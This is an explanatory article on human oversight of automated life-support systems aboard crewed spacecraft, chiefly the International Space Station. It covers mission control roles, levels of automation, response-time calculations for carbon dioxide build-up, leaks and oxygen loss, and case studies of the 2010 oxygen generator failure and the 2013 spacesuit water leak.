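# Human oversight of autonomous spacecraft systems: life-support failures and the limits of attention

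## Life support, crews and flight controllers

Human oversight of autonomous spacecraft systems means watching, correcting and overruling equipment that otherwise runs itself. The clearest case on a crewed spacecraft is life support, which keeps cabin pressure, oxygen, carbon dioxide, temperature and water within survivable limits. NASA calls this equipment the environmental control and life support system (ECLSS). Software runs most of it from minute to minute. When something fails in a way nobody planned for, astronauts and specialists on the ground have to work out what went wrong and what to do about it.

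The longest record of running such equipment comes from the International Space Station, where crews have lived continuously since 2000. NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by the people who operate the station, gives its pressurized volume as 916 cubic metres, about that of a Boeing 747. The station consists of two joined segments. Russia runs one, and the other, the US segment, includes the European and Japanese modules and the Canadian robotics. Russia also supplies some of the life support, including extra equipment for removing carbon dioxide and trace contaminants (NASA, 2015).

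### The machines

Chen, Reuland and colleagues, engineers who manage the US segment's life support, describe it machine by machine in the conference paper *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (2025). They start from the fact that engineers usually develop and test each machine alone, although the crew depends on all of them working together.

The station keeps its cabin pressure between 724 and 770 millimetres of mercury (14.0 to 14.9 pounds per square inch), which is close to the pressure at sea level and lets the crew live without spacesuits. Pressure control assemblies measure the total pressure, raise an alarm if it falls quickly, let in oxygen or nitrogen, and release air if the pressure climbs too high.

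Oxygen comes mainly from water. The oxygen generation assembly passes a current through purified water to split it into hydrogen and oxygen, and releases only the oxygen into the cabin. If a sensor detects hydrogen in the oxygen stream, the controller shuts the assembly down.

The carbon dioxide removal assembly takes the carbon dioxide that the crew exhales out of the air with molecular sieves, materials that trap gases by the size of their molecules. The assembly then vents the gas to space or feeds it to a Sabatier reactor, which combines it with the leftover hydrogen to make methane and water. A separate unit removes the trace gases that plastics, electronics and people give off. The major constituent analyzer measures how much of each main gas is in the cabin air.

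The common cabin air assemblies control temperature and humidity. Each has a fan, a cold surface on which moisture condenses, and a separator that draws off the water. Other fans move air between modules, because air does not circulate on its own in weightlessness and exhaled gas would collect in pockets. Water loops carry heat from people and computers away from the cabin and transfer it to external ammonia loops.

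The station reuses the water that the separators collect and the water it distills from urine. A water processor filters and chemically treats both until they are fit to drink. The share of water recovered depends on the date and on which equipment is working. NASA's *Environmental Control and Life Support Systems (ECLSS)*, an encyclopedia page, gives about 90 percent. Chen and colleagues give about 98 percent for the system with its newest addition, a unit that extracts water from the brine left after distillation. A flight controller quoted below calls 98 percent an upper limit, reached only when everything runs as it should.

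This recycling makes the machines depend on one another. Oxygen is made from the drinking water, so a problem in the water processor can become a problem with the air. Carbon dioxide removal needs cool, fairly dry air from the cabin air assembly. The Node 3 module has only one such assembly, so if it is lost, the carbon dioxide equipment there has to be powered down too. The US laboratory has two, so if one is lost, changing a valve position restores the supply. A low reading on one machine may therefore come from a problem in another, which is a large part of why diagnosis is hard.

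### The people on console

Each International Space Station partner has its own control centre. The US segment is controlled from Houston and the Russian segment from Korolev, near Moscow; other centres are in Germany, Japan, Canada and Huntsville, Alabama. NASA is responsible for safety across the whole station. In Houston, a flight director leads a room of flight controllers, each of whom monitors one spacecraft system and can command it. Controllers sit at workstations called consoles, which receive telemetry, the measurements radioed down from the spacecraft.

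The life-support console is called ETHOS, for environmental and thermal operating systems. In NASA's podcast episode *Mission Control* (2025), ETHOS controller Brendan Lutes says the console covers about 20 separate pieces of equipment, each with its own group of experts in offices elsewhere. The ETHOS controller also leads the response to emergencies aboard. During the day, staff in two back rooms one floor up support him. An analyst in one room tracks water and projects how fast the crew is using oxygen, and a controller in the other can send commands to the equipment, as ETHOS can. Mission control works three shifts, and the back rooms are empty at night, so the ETHOS controller relies on whoever else is in the main room.

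Another group, the Mission Evaluation Room, is made up of engineers who know the hardware's design and requirements. Flight controllers work from written procedures and experience. When neither covers a situation, the controllers ask these engineers which options the hardware can withstand.

The team of experts on the ground is large for so small a crew. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues) reports 15 to 20 experts in the front room and more than 80 in the daytime network, including the back rooms and the Mission Evaluation Room. *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues), the same research group's main account of how the agency handles failures, also reports more than 80, with over 600 years of combined experience on specific systems.

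Six or seven people live aboard the station, and planners divide their working day into five-minute blocks. Buckland and colleagues write that crew members typically have no access to the telemetry the ground monitors, and that nobody expects them to monitor it. The crew can hear alarms, see the composition of the cabin air and set the temperature of a module, but they see only a small part of the evidence. Their training is also broader but less detailed than a controller's. Buckland and colleagues (2022) say in slides on the same work that a controller needs about two years to certify as an operator on a single system. An astronaut spends about two years as a candidate and about two more training for a particular flight, and life support is one of nearly twenty subjects.

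### Four steps from fault to repair

An anomaly is unexpected system behaviour, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Buckland and colleagues divide the response into four steps: detect the anomaly, diagnose it, decide what to do, and act in time. Each step depends on the one before. A fast repair can do harm if the diagnosis was wrong, and even a correct repair is useless if it comes too late.

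*Detect.* Software does the quickest part of detection by comparing measurements with set limits and raising an alarm. People on the ground do most of the rest, and by studying the data patiently they can spot some faults well before they become urgent. Chen and colleagues give the example of a cabin heat exchanger wearing out. Water begins to splash past it into the duct, where a sensor detects it. As the exchanger degrades, these wet readings come more often and last longer, and engineers use the trend to decide when to replace it. The crew contributes less, though an astronaut may well notice that a module has become uncomfortable.

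*Diagnose.* Controllers and engineers on the ground do almost all of this step. They form a hypothesis about the cause, test it, and revise it. They have design data and records that the crew lacks, and enough people to pursue several explanations at once. The crew carries out tests that require physical work, under direction from the ground, but controllers may run a test that needs only a command without the crew knowing.

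The ground also decides how to respond, except where engineers have approved an automatic response in advance. Mission control and the Mission Evaluation Room list the possible repairs and compare their risk, benefit, cost and demand on the crew's time. Resupply makes the choice easier. If a repair uses up the spare part on board, a cargo ship can bring another, and extra oxygen can give controllers more time to decide what to do about a leak.

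*Act.* Software, controllers and astronauts share the work most evenly at this stage. Software carries out safing, a pre-approved automatic response that puts equipment into a safer state before anyone has diagnosed the fault. For example, it shuts down the oxygen generator when the generator's sensor detects hydrogen. Controllers send commands by radio and complete some procedures without involving the crew. Astronauts do whatever needs physical access while controllers follow along, often reading the steps aloud. Sometimes the crew stops and waits while controllers look at the data and debate how to continue.

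A failure in 2013 shows how far this division of labour can go. *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low-Earth Orbit* (Vera, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) describes how one of the station's two external cooling loops became too cold. Water in a heat exchanger could have frozen and broken the barrier that keeps ammonia away from the crew, so software shut the loop down. The other loop could not cool everything, and electrical equipment began to lose its cooling. Flight controllers told the crew to carry on with the normal schedule. They moved some equipment to the other loop, turned other equipment off and restarted the pump, but the first loop stayed too cold. They spent seven days testing a control valve and trying ways around it, all by command from Earth, before deciding to replace the pump module on a spacewalk. Apart from switching off some equipment at the end of the first day, the crew had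 little to do until preparations for the spacewalk began.

The software correctly stopped the pump, and did so faster than people could have met and decided to, but it could not explain why the loop was cold.

### In the loop, on the loop, and in between

Engineers describe a person overseeing an autonomous system as either in the loop or on the loop. When a person is in the loop, a consequential action waits for their decision. A person on the loop watches and can step in, but the action goes ahead if they do nothing.

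Life support on the station mixes automated and manual control, even within a single function such as supplying oxygen. Readings from the major constituent analyzer could control the valves that add oxygen to the cabin without human involvement, but Chen and colleagues report that ground control usually manages this. The generator that makes much of the oxygen shuts itself down without human approval.

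The standard way of describing such mixtures comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), three human-factors researchers, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They use a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help and the person does everything; at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. Most of the practical argument is about the middle:

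| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if approved | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time | Can veto before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Learns of it afterwards |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 takes a person from being in the loop to being on the loop. Their screen and knowledge stay the same, but the system now acts unless they object in time, so an action can go ahead because they were briefly distracted.

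More importantly, they propose that one system can have different levels of automation for different kinds of work. They divide the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These correspond roughly to the steps of anomaly response, although detection involves some analysis as well as data gathering. A designer could automate data gathering almost completely, have software propose explanations, and still leave the choice of action to a person. The station is already somewhat like this, with a great deal of automatic measurement, some automatic action and very little automatic diagnosis.

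Other scales give a whole vehicle a single grade. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) sorts satellites into six levels, largely by what the onboard software may do without an operator's approval. At level 0, a satellite can put itself into a safe mode and the ground does everything else. At level 2, it can plan a response to a fault but may not start it, and at level 3 it may start the response itself. Baker and Phillips intend the levels for explaining satellites to lawmakers and the public, and a single grade suits that purpose. A single grade is too coarse for a crewed station, which would score near the bottom on its handling of unplanned failures although its software runs pumps, valves and fans all day.

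Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advise designers to choose each level of automation first by how it affects the people still operating the system, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A person can know some of these without the rest. A controller may see that the oxygen reading is falling without knowing whether the generator has weakened or the cabin is leaking. A controller who knows it is the generator may still be unable to say when the level will become dangerous, which is largely why the back-room analyst makes projections. Situation awareness also varies between people and over time. During the 2013 failure, the controllers knew far more about the state of the cooling loop than the crew did, but this did little harm because the controllers were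 the ones who had to act.

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. It depends on how many things need attention, how soon, and whether they can be handled one at a time. In 2013, restarting the pump, finding the fault and protecting the equipment that was losing its cooling all had to begin at once, so mission control gave the jobs to different people. Workload can also be very low for hours and then rise in seconds. Lutes describes a night shift with few people around and no daytime routine, until a failure appears on the display and the controller's heart starts to race.

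## How much time a life-support failure leaves

How much that controller can do depends largely on how soon the failure will hurt someone. The time to effect is the time between a failure and harm to the crew or vehicle that nobody can then prevent. All four steps of the response have to fit inside it:

**detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time to effect**

The time available to respond starts running out when the equipment fails, not when the alarm sounds, so a fault that nobody notices for an hour leaves one hour less to fix it. Far from Earth, radio delay adds to the time a response takes. Engineers can shorten the response by automating a step or by making a decision before the flight. They can also extend the time available, for instance by carrying spare filters or bottled gas.

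Many dangerous failures leave time to think. According to an earlier NASA analysis of the station's first two years, cited by Beard (2020) in *Characterization of How CO2 Level May Impact Crew Performance*, an event that could have led to the loss of the crew or the mission occurred about once every two months. The analysts judged a third of these events time-critical.

Simple physics gives the time a crew has to respond to a leak or a build-up of carbon dioxide. The calculations compare seven people in the station's 916 cubic metres with four people in a 20-cubic-metre capsule, close in size to Orion, NASA's spacecraft for flights to the Moon. *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (Tobias and McMillan, 2023) puts Orion at about 2 percent of a station of roughly 30,000 cubic feet, or 17 cubic metres out of 850. *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations* (Chen,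 Walker and Williams, 2025) gives the station 899 cubic metres of free air in 2011, before its newest large module arrived. Using either of these station volumes instead would change the station results by less than a tenth.

### Carbon dioxide

NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023), a technical brief, gives a crew member's output as 1.04 kilograms a day with exercise and 0.91 without. At 1 kilogram a day, a person exhales about 0.95 moles an hour. The ideal gas law converts that into a rise in partial pressure, the share of the cabin pressure that one gas contributes:

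**rise per hour = (people × moles per person per hour × R × T) / V**

Here R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the temperature (295 kelvin, or 22 °C) and V is the volume of air. One person in one cubic metre would add 17.4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) an hour. Four people in the capsule therefore add about 3.5 mmHg an hour, and seven people on the station add about 0.13. A rise of 6 mmHg takes 1.75 hours in the capsule and 45 hours on the station.

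The calculation assumes that all carbon dioxide removal has stopped and that fans keep the air mixed. In a partial failure, the gas builds up much more slowly. If the station's equipment could still absorb the output of six of the seven people, the same rise would take about 13 days. By NASA's figures, a person exercising hard produces about eleven times as much carbon dioxide as a person asleep, so cancelling exercise gives the crew more time. Poor mixing leaves them less, because the gas can build up around someone's head while a fixed sensor across the module reads normal.

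Outdoor air on Earth contains about 0.3 mmHg of carbon dioxide, and NASA requires a spacecraft to keep the one-hour average at or below 3 mmHg. NASA reissued the standard in July 2026, and its change log lists no material change to that limit (NASA, 2026). The station often exceeds the limit. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) gives a typical range of 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg. Starting from 3 mmHg, a rise of 6 mmHg would bring the cabin to 9 mmHg, the top of the range that NASA's brief reports for the station.

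Crews have reported headaches at carbon dioxide levels of 2.8 to 4.5 mmHg, and fatigue, poor sleep and nausea above 4.5. The brief calls this evidence anecdotal, and weightlessness also causes headaches by shifting fluid towards the head. A study of 49 station astronauts, 19 of whom reported headaches, provides firmer evidence. It found that keeping the risk of headache below 1 percent would require a seven-day average under 2.5 mmHg. Researchers disagree about whether such levels also impair thinking.

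None of these numbers marks a sudden threshold for harm. NASA removed carbon dioxide from its list of maximum allowable concentrations because the gas did not fit that scheme, and now manages it by the loss of health and performance the agency expects. The 6 mmHg rise is best read as a deadline for the crew to act, with some margin left before lasting harm. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, three astronauts sheltered in a lunar module supplied for two, and the carbon dioxide reached 14.9 mmHg. They were still able to follow instructions from the ground to build an adapter from plastic bags, tape and a suit hose, and the level fell to 1 mmHg. From a starting level of 3 mmHg, the four-person capsule would reach 14.9 mmHg in about three and a half hours.

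### A hole in the hull

When air escapes into a vacuum, it leaves through the narrowest part of the hole at the local speed of sound. Engineers call this choked flow. The loss at any moment is proportional to the pressure still inside, so the pressure decays exponentially:

**P(t) = P₀ × e^(−t/τ), where τ = V / (199 m/s × A)**

P₀ is the starting pressure, A is the area of the hole, and τ is the time the pressure takes to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. The 199 metres per second is the speed of sound in cabin air, 344 metres per second, multiplied by 0.58 to account for the air thinning and cooling as it accelerates into the hole.

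For a hole of 1 square centimetre, about 11 millimetres across, τ is 17 minutes in the capsule and nearly 13 hours on the station. Pressure falls from 101 to 70 kilopascals, roughly the air pressure at an altitude of 3,000 metres, in 6 minutes in the capsule and 4.7 hours on the station. A hole with ten times the area would cut the station's time to 28 minutes.

The formula assumes constant temperature, perfect mixing through open hatches and no make-up gas. It also assumes a smooth hole. A ragged one passes less air, so the true times would be somewhat longer.

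Astronauts cannot see the size of the hole, but they do not need to. The current pressure and its rate of fall together give τ. Tobias and McMillan set out the formula the crew uses for reserve time, the time left before the cabin reaches 490 mmHg (65 kilopascals):

**reserve time = P × ln(490/P) / (dP/dt)**

At 490 mmHg some key equipment stops working, and the risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body, has already begun to rise. A cabin at 760 mmHg that is losing 1 mmHg a minute has 334 minutes, or about five and a half hours. The 1 square centimetre hole leaks at almost exactly this rate.

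Onboard computers calculate the reserve time, but crews also learn to do it with a hand-held pressure gauge, a watch and printed charts, in case the leak has cut them off from a computer. The astronaut Thirsk (2015), in *Crew response to rapid station depressurization*, describes this calculation as the crew's first action. They then check that their return vehicle is airtight and close hatches to find the leaking section. If closing a hatch leaves the crew on the leaking side, they have a smaller volume of air and therefore less time. With a third of the station's volume, the five and a half hours would shrink to less than two, so the crew recalculates after closing each hatch. If the reserve time falls to ten minutes, they stop searching, retreat to a section they know isn't leaking and close it off.

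In the capsule, the same hole leaves a reserve time of about seven minutes at the start, which is too short to begin a search under the station's rule. Tobias and McMillan make the same comparison for real vehicles. A loss of pressure that takes 6.5 hours on the station would take less than 10 minutes on Orion. An Orion crew therefore starts putting on spacesuits at once, without looking for the leak, while the vehicle closes its vent valves and adds oxygen. When cabin pressure falls to 8 pounds per square inch (55 kilopascals), the vehicle holds it there for up to an hour by replacing the gas that leaks out. The suits can then support the crew for up to six days, long enough to return from the Moon.

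Many leaks are far slower. According to Chen, Walker and Williams, the station's teams call a leak rapid at 0.87 mmHg a minute or more, fast from 0.4 up to 0.87, and slow below 0.4. The 1 square centimetre hole only just counts as rapid. The smallest leak the station can reliably detect, 2 mmHg a day, would take more than five months to bring the cabin down to 490 mmHg if nobody replaced the air.

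### Ranking the failures

The table ranks seven failures by how soon they threaten the crew. The times for leaks, carbon dioxide and oxygen are calculated. The others are judgements based on NASA's crew response procedures and on past failures.

| Failure | On the station | In a 20 m³ capsule | What the time allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Seconds to minutes | The same, with nowhere to retreat | Automatic response, then memorised actions |
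| Toxic release (ammonia) | Seconds to minutes | The same for a comparable gas | Automatic isolation, then memorised actions |
| Leak, 1 cm² hole | About 5 hours | 6 minutes | Station: a practised search. Capsule: suits at once |
| Loss of cooling | Hours for equipment, longer for people | Shorter, depending on the heat load | Quick protection of equipment, then diagnosis |
| Loss of carbon dioxide removal | About 2 days | Under 2 hours | Station: deliberation. Capsule: a prepared backup |
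| Loss of oxygen generation or supply | About a week | About 6 hours | Station: deliberation. Capsule: a prepared backup |
| Loss of water recovery | Days to weeks, set by stored water | Set by the water carried | Deliberation |

*Fire and toxic gas.* There is no equation for how much time a fire leaves, as there is for a leak. NASA has crews memorise their first actions wherever any delay could greatly increase the danger. When a smoke detector triggers the fire alarm, software stops the fans and the oxygen supply. It also cuts power to the equipment rack if the detector is inside one. The crew gathers in a safe place and accounts for everyone before looking for the source. They also measure the combustion products. The station's threshold for wearing masks is 200 parts per million of carbon monoxide, or 5 of hydrogen chloride or hydrogen cyanide, on the assumption that nobody stays at those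 levels for more than four hours.

An ammonia leak from the cooling system leaves even less room for judgement. Software monitors the internal water loops for the change in pressure and fluid level that a ruptured heat exchanger would cause, then raises the alarm and shuts off airflow between modules. Before diagnosing anything, the crew put on masks, leave the US segment for the Russian segment or their return vehicle, and close the hatches behind them. Tobias and McMillan write that crews learn to treat any toxic-atmosphere alarm as ammonia unless a crewmate has reported a spill. Losing some work to a mistaken evacuation is better than risking death by waiting to be sure.

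Most other spills raise no automatic alarm, so the person who sees one has to judge it. Toxicologists rate materials from 0 (nonhazardous) to 4 (most hazardous) before launch, so the crew doesn't have to work out how dangerous a substance is during a spill.

*Leaks.* Within 30 seconds of the alarm, software must close every valve that could vent air overboard. It also stops the fans and any automatic supply of gas, so that the crew can hear the leak and measure it accurately. According to Curry and Prokhorov (2002) in *International Space Station (ISS) Responses to Rapid Depressurization*, the crew may then look for the leak if time allows. NASA designs the crew's first actions in all these emergencies to work without help from Mission Control, because the station may be out of radio contact when the alarm sounds.

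*Cooling* has the least certain place in the ranking, because the time depends on which loop has failed and how much equipment is running. In the 2013 failure, controllers had to protect electronics on the first day, but they could spend a week on the diagnosis because the second loop still worked. A cooling failure can leave less time if it also stops carbon dioxide removal. The crew may then have to plan around the build-up of that gas, even if the cabin is still comfortable.

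By NASA's figures, each person uses 0.82 kilograms of oxygen a day. With no new supply, oxygen pressure would fall by 3.6 mmHg a day on the station and by 3.9 mmHg an hour in the capsule. At sea level, inhaled air has an oxygen pressure of about 150 mmHg after the airways moisten it. NASA requires a health monitoring plan before a crew may live at 127 mmHg. The cabin can lose about 24 mmHg of oxygen before reaching that point, which takes nearly a week on the station and six hours in the capsule. Stored oxygen extends both times. Carbon dioxide becomes a problem first in a sealed cabin, because people exhale almost as many molecules of it as they consume of oxygen but can tolerate a much smaller rise in carbon dioxide than fall in oxygen.

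A water-supply failure leaves even more time. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) sets a minimum of 2.5 litres per person per day, so every 100 litres in storage lasts seven people nearly six days. Spaceflight101's *Maintenance Work on Tap for Space Station Crew* describes a series of faults in the station's air conditioning, urine processor and water processor. None put the crew in immediate danger, but recovery took more than 15 hours of crew time.

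A very slow leak can leave years to respond. In 2019, engineers noticed that the International Space Station was losing more air than usual, and they traced the loss to a transfer tunnel in the Russian segment. Cosmonauts sealed two cracks in 2021, but the tunnel kept leaking. During another repair in 2026, according to Astronomy's *ISS crew back to normal after emergency shelter order*, NASA had crew members shelter in their spacecraft as a precaution. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, then paused the work so engineers could study new data, and the crew returned to its normal routine.

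## What software handles alone and why people handle the rest

Fire, toxic gas and large leaks leave no time for discussion, so software responds first. Engineers call the general method fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). It is fast because engineers write each response before launch. They can only do this for faults they have thought of, so people handle most of the others.

### How the software responds

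Fault detection usually starts with a limit check. Software repeatedly compares a measurement with an upper and a lower bound, and reacts when the measurement crosses one. Sensors sometimes give stray readings, so engineers often make the software wait for several bad readings in a row before it reacts. If a healthy sensor gives one false reading in a thousand, and the errors are independent, any three readings in a row will all be false about one time in a billion. Waiting also slows the response to a real fault.

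Limit checks also miss any fault that leaves the readings within bounds. A cabin may stay at an acceptable temperature for an hour after its heater fails. Software can detect the failure sooner by comparing the readings with a model of how the equipment should behave, but a mistake in the model can cause a false alarm or hide a fault.

Isolation means finding the part that has failed. If three sensors measure the same pressure, software can ignore one that disagrees with the other two. With only two sensors, it can detect a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. Software can also switch to spare parts one at a time. If water stops flowing and a spare pump restores it, the first pump was probably at fault.

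The simplest recovery is to turn off the suspect unit and start a spare. This works well unless both units fail from the same cause, as when both pumps draw the same contaminated water. When no spare exists, or the software cannot isolate the fault, the remaining option is safing, or putting the system into a safe state.

*From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025), a set of slides by a NASA scientist who studies how crews and machines work together, shows these automatic responses as the first layer of a spacecraft's defences. The next layer is other responses prepared before the flight, followed by the knowledge of the people on the ground. Vera describes the response procedures as "one failure deep". A procedure for a broken pump, for example, generally assumes that the rest of the system is working.

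Faults can combine in too many ways for engineers to cover them all by writing more procedures. If each of the 20 or so machines on the life-support console could fail in ten ways, there would be 200 single faults to prepare for, 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million sets of three. Most of those combinations would be harmless or extremely unlikely, but someone would have to work out which ones.

### A probe can wait for help

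When an uncrewed probe has a fault that its software cannot resolve, it can usually enter safe mode. It turns off its instruments, keeps itself powered and warm, points its antenna at Earth and waits for instructions. NASA's New Horizons probe did this after its main computer became overloaded on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way. Engineers found the cause and returned the probe to service by 7 July, but it missed some planned observations.

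A crew needs breathable air even if engineers take three days to find a fault. Without carbon dioxide removal, the crew would have less than two hours in a small capsule and about two days on the station. A cabin therefore needs equipment that keeps working after a failure (fail-operational design), as well as equipment that stops safely.

Software can shut down one life-support machine if another can take over its work. The oxygen generator can shut itself down because the station has other sources of oxygen. But each shutdown leaves the station with less backup, as the 2013 cooling-loop failure showed.

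### What NASA requires for the crew

NASA uses a process called human rating to certify that a spacecraft can carry people. The 2017 edition of its rules, NPR 8705.2C, requires the spacecraft to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event, such as the death of a crew member. The spacecraft must also detect faults in critical systems and report them to the crew. Functions that keep the crew alive must work without help from Earth.

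The rules require the spacecraft to be able to isolate or recover from potentially catastrophic faults that engineers identified during development. They rely on spare capacity and on people to handle the faults nobody identified. The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control a system wherever doing so is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an aborted flight.

The crew must also be able to override the software manually, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. A separate rule gives them manual control of the spacecraft's path and orientation, except during parts of the climb through the atmosphere, when the vehicle may have too little structural or thermal margin for manual steering to help.

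NASA-STD-3001, the health and human-factors standard that also sets the carbon dioxide limit, applies the same principle to automation in general by requiring that the crew be able to both shut down and override automated systems.

An override switch is only useful to someone who can tell when the software is wrong. An astronaut who turns a stopped oxygen generator back on may restore the supply or start a fire, depending on why it stopped. Station crews see little of the telemetry that would show the reason. Vera's list of what a distant crew will need includes the ability to inhibit automatic actions and onboard analysis of the telemetry.

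### How often a crew needs help

Buckland and colleagues used flight records to estimate how often spacecraft have faults that need urgent expert attention. Over its life, the station averaged 1.7 significant anomalies a year that needed urgent diagnosis by Mission Control. The rate was 3 to 4 a year during the "burn-in" phase, when a new vehicle's weak parts and design mistakes come to light. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on Mission Control to deal with significant anomalies as they happened.

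Vera gives the counts behind these rates. The station's average of 1.7 a year comes from 33 incidents, which implies a little over 19 years of operation. Apollo's mission reports list 362 anomalies, and the NASA group counted 35 of them as significant, or about three per mission. Deciding which anomalies were urgent or significant took judgement, so another team using the same records might have reached somewhat different totals.

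If anomalies occur independently and at a constant average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one during a mission is then:

**P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λt)**

Here λ is the number of urgent anomalies per year and t is the mission length in years. For 30 days at the station's average rate, λt is 1.7 × 30/365, or 0.14, which gives a 13 percent chance of at least one urgent anomaly. For a Mars mission of two and a half years, λt is 4.25, so the crew should expect about four urgent anomalies and would have only a 1.4 percent chance of avoiding them.

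| Anomalies per year | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Expected number in 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (station average) | 13% | 4.3 |
| 3 (burn-in, low) | 22% | 7.5 |
| 4 (burn-in, high) | 28% | 10 |

The last column assumes a constant rate throughout the mission, which is pessimistic for the two burn-in rows. In *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles*, Wu, Parisi and colleagues (2024) put the likelihood of an unanticipated major malfunction above 10 percent for a 30-day mission. They belong to the same research group and draw on much the same flight history, so their figure is not an independent check.

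The station's rate is somewhat uncertain because it is based on only 33 incidents. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.4 incidents a year, which would put the chance of at least one incident in 30 days between 9 and 18 percent. It is even less certain that the rate applies to other spacecraft.

Apollo's record gives reason to doubt that the station's anomaly rate would hold on other missions. Apollo's 11 crewed flights had 35 significant anomalies in about 104 days, or one every three days, while the station averages one every seven months. The two counts do not use identical definitions, and Apollo packed launches, dockings and landings into short flights with 1960s equipment. Even so, a gap of about seventyfold shows how much the rate can depend on the vehicle and what its crew is doing.

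A Mars ship might do better than the station because it would probably be smaller, with fewer machines to fail. But it would also be new, and its crew would have to repair it for years without fresh supplies, so it might do worse. The station's rate also reflects the work of its large ground team, which catches some problems early. Without that team, some faults that now count as routine could become urgent.

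NASA's Human System Risk Board ranks about 30 risks to astronauts by likelihood and consequence. It gives its highest rating, red, to the risk that a crew will be unable to deal with such failures on lunar missions longer than 30 days and on any Mars mission. On shorter lunar missions, the board expects help from the ground to keep the consequences under control. The longer missions are more dangerous partly because they leave more time for something to break, but mainly because the crew would have less help and fewer spare parts, and could not easily come home.

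### The oxygen generator stops

The station's oxygen generator failed on 5 July 2010, and Wu and colleagues reconstruct the response from engineering records. The fault was in the cell stack, which splits water and sits inside the hydrogen dome, a unit that astronauts can replace as a whole. The stack's voltage rose too high, and the generator shut down. That stopped oxygen production in the US segment and left the station relying on the Russian generator, Elektron.

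The automatic response ended there. The high voltage showed that the stack was malfunctioning, but not why or whether it was dangerous. Controllers first considered running the generator as it was, which would have kept the spare dome in reserve. But they worried that damaged membranes inside the stack might let hydrogen leak into the oxygen line and cause a fire or an explosion.

Investigators also found that earlier samples of the generator's water were more acidic than expected, so the problem might extend beyond the stack to the loop that circulated water through it. If so, replacing the dome alone would put a new stack into the same acidic water. Two days after the failure, following extensive analysis and work on procedures, the ground team decided to flush the loop and install the spare dome.

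When the crew disconnected the oxygen hose during the repair, they saw unexpected moisture. The flush, which ground controllers commanded, also ran more slowly than planned. Wu and colleagues note that it took specific expertise to recognise either of these as unusual. Then a remote power controller, which works like a circuit breaker, tripped and the generator shut down again. Ground controllers tried several times to restart it, without success, and sent the crew back to their normal work.

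The generator's data showed that its computer had recorded a "math fault", a calculation error that makes the generator shut down. Engineers traced the error to unusual sensor readings during the flush. The repair had triggered the generator's automatic protection, but until they knew that, they had to consider that a second part might have failed.

The crew and controllers completed the flush the next day, at least three days after the original failure. Engineers held back the riskier next job, replacing the dome, until they had explained the math fault and judged it unlikely to happen again. The replacement then succeeded.

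The station could tolerate the delay because Elektron was still running and the cabin air alone would have lasted about a week. In a small capsule without stored oxygen or a second generator, this way of working would have been far too slow.

Vera's slides list four things that flight controllers consider when they make decisions. They consider the time to effect, which was long in this case, and the next worst outcome, meaning the further failure that would do the most harm, such as hydrogen reaching the oxygen line. They also look for a common cause behind several symptoms, and for confirming cues, the other evidence that should be present if their explanation is right.

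Software can take over a fault only after someone has understood it. Engineers could have programmed the generator to respond to high voltage and acidic water by calling for a flush and a new dome, but they had no reason to do so before they had seen the failure. Astronauts later sent the old dome back to Earth for a detailed investigation, and engineers can use what they learn from such work to write new automatic responses.

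### Water in the helmet

People also misdiagnose faults, and one misdiagnosis nearly killed the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano during a spacewalk in July 2013. NASA's mishap report traces the error to a spacewalk a week earlier, on 9 July. When Parmitano came back inside, the crew found between half a litre and a litre of water in his helmet. They suspected his drink bag, and the ground team accepted this explanation without investigating the spacesuit.

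Parmitano went out again in the same suit on 16 July. About 44 minutes into the spacewalk, he reported water at the back of his head. He, his crewmate Christopher Cassidy and the ground team discussed whether it was sweat or a leak from the drink bag or the suit's cooling system. Mission Control ended the spacewalk 23 minutes after his first report.

In weightlessness, water clings to surfaces and spreads instead of draining away. As Parmitano returned to the airlock, the water covered his eyes, ears and nose, and he had trouble seeing and communicating. Once the airlock was back at cabin pressure, his crewmates removed the helmet, which had contained more than a litre of water.

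The leak came from the suit's life support, so changing the drink bag had not fixed it. Contamination had blocked small holes in a device that separates water from the air circulating through the suit, and water had spilled into the air supply.

The mishap board found several reasons for the mistake. People in the station programme believed that drink bags leaked, and they had grown used to small amounts of water in helmets. Controllers were reluctant to open a formal investigation because they expected it to take a lot of work. Pressure to keep as much crew time as possible for research also contributed. Nobody had thought through how water from the ventilation system would behave in weightlessness. The board concluded that a proper investigation of the first leak could have prevented the second.

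The team had settled on a familiar explanation, a leaking drink bag, without looking for evidence to confirm it. A drink bag can release only as much water as it holds, and a controlled test of the suit without one would have shown whether water was still getting in. In 2010, the generator had stopped and would not run again until somebody found out why. But the first helmet leak ended with the spacewalk, so the team did not have to keep looking.

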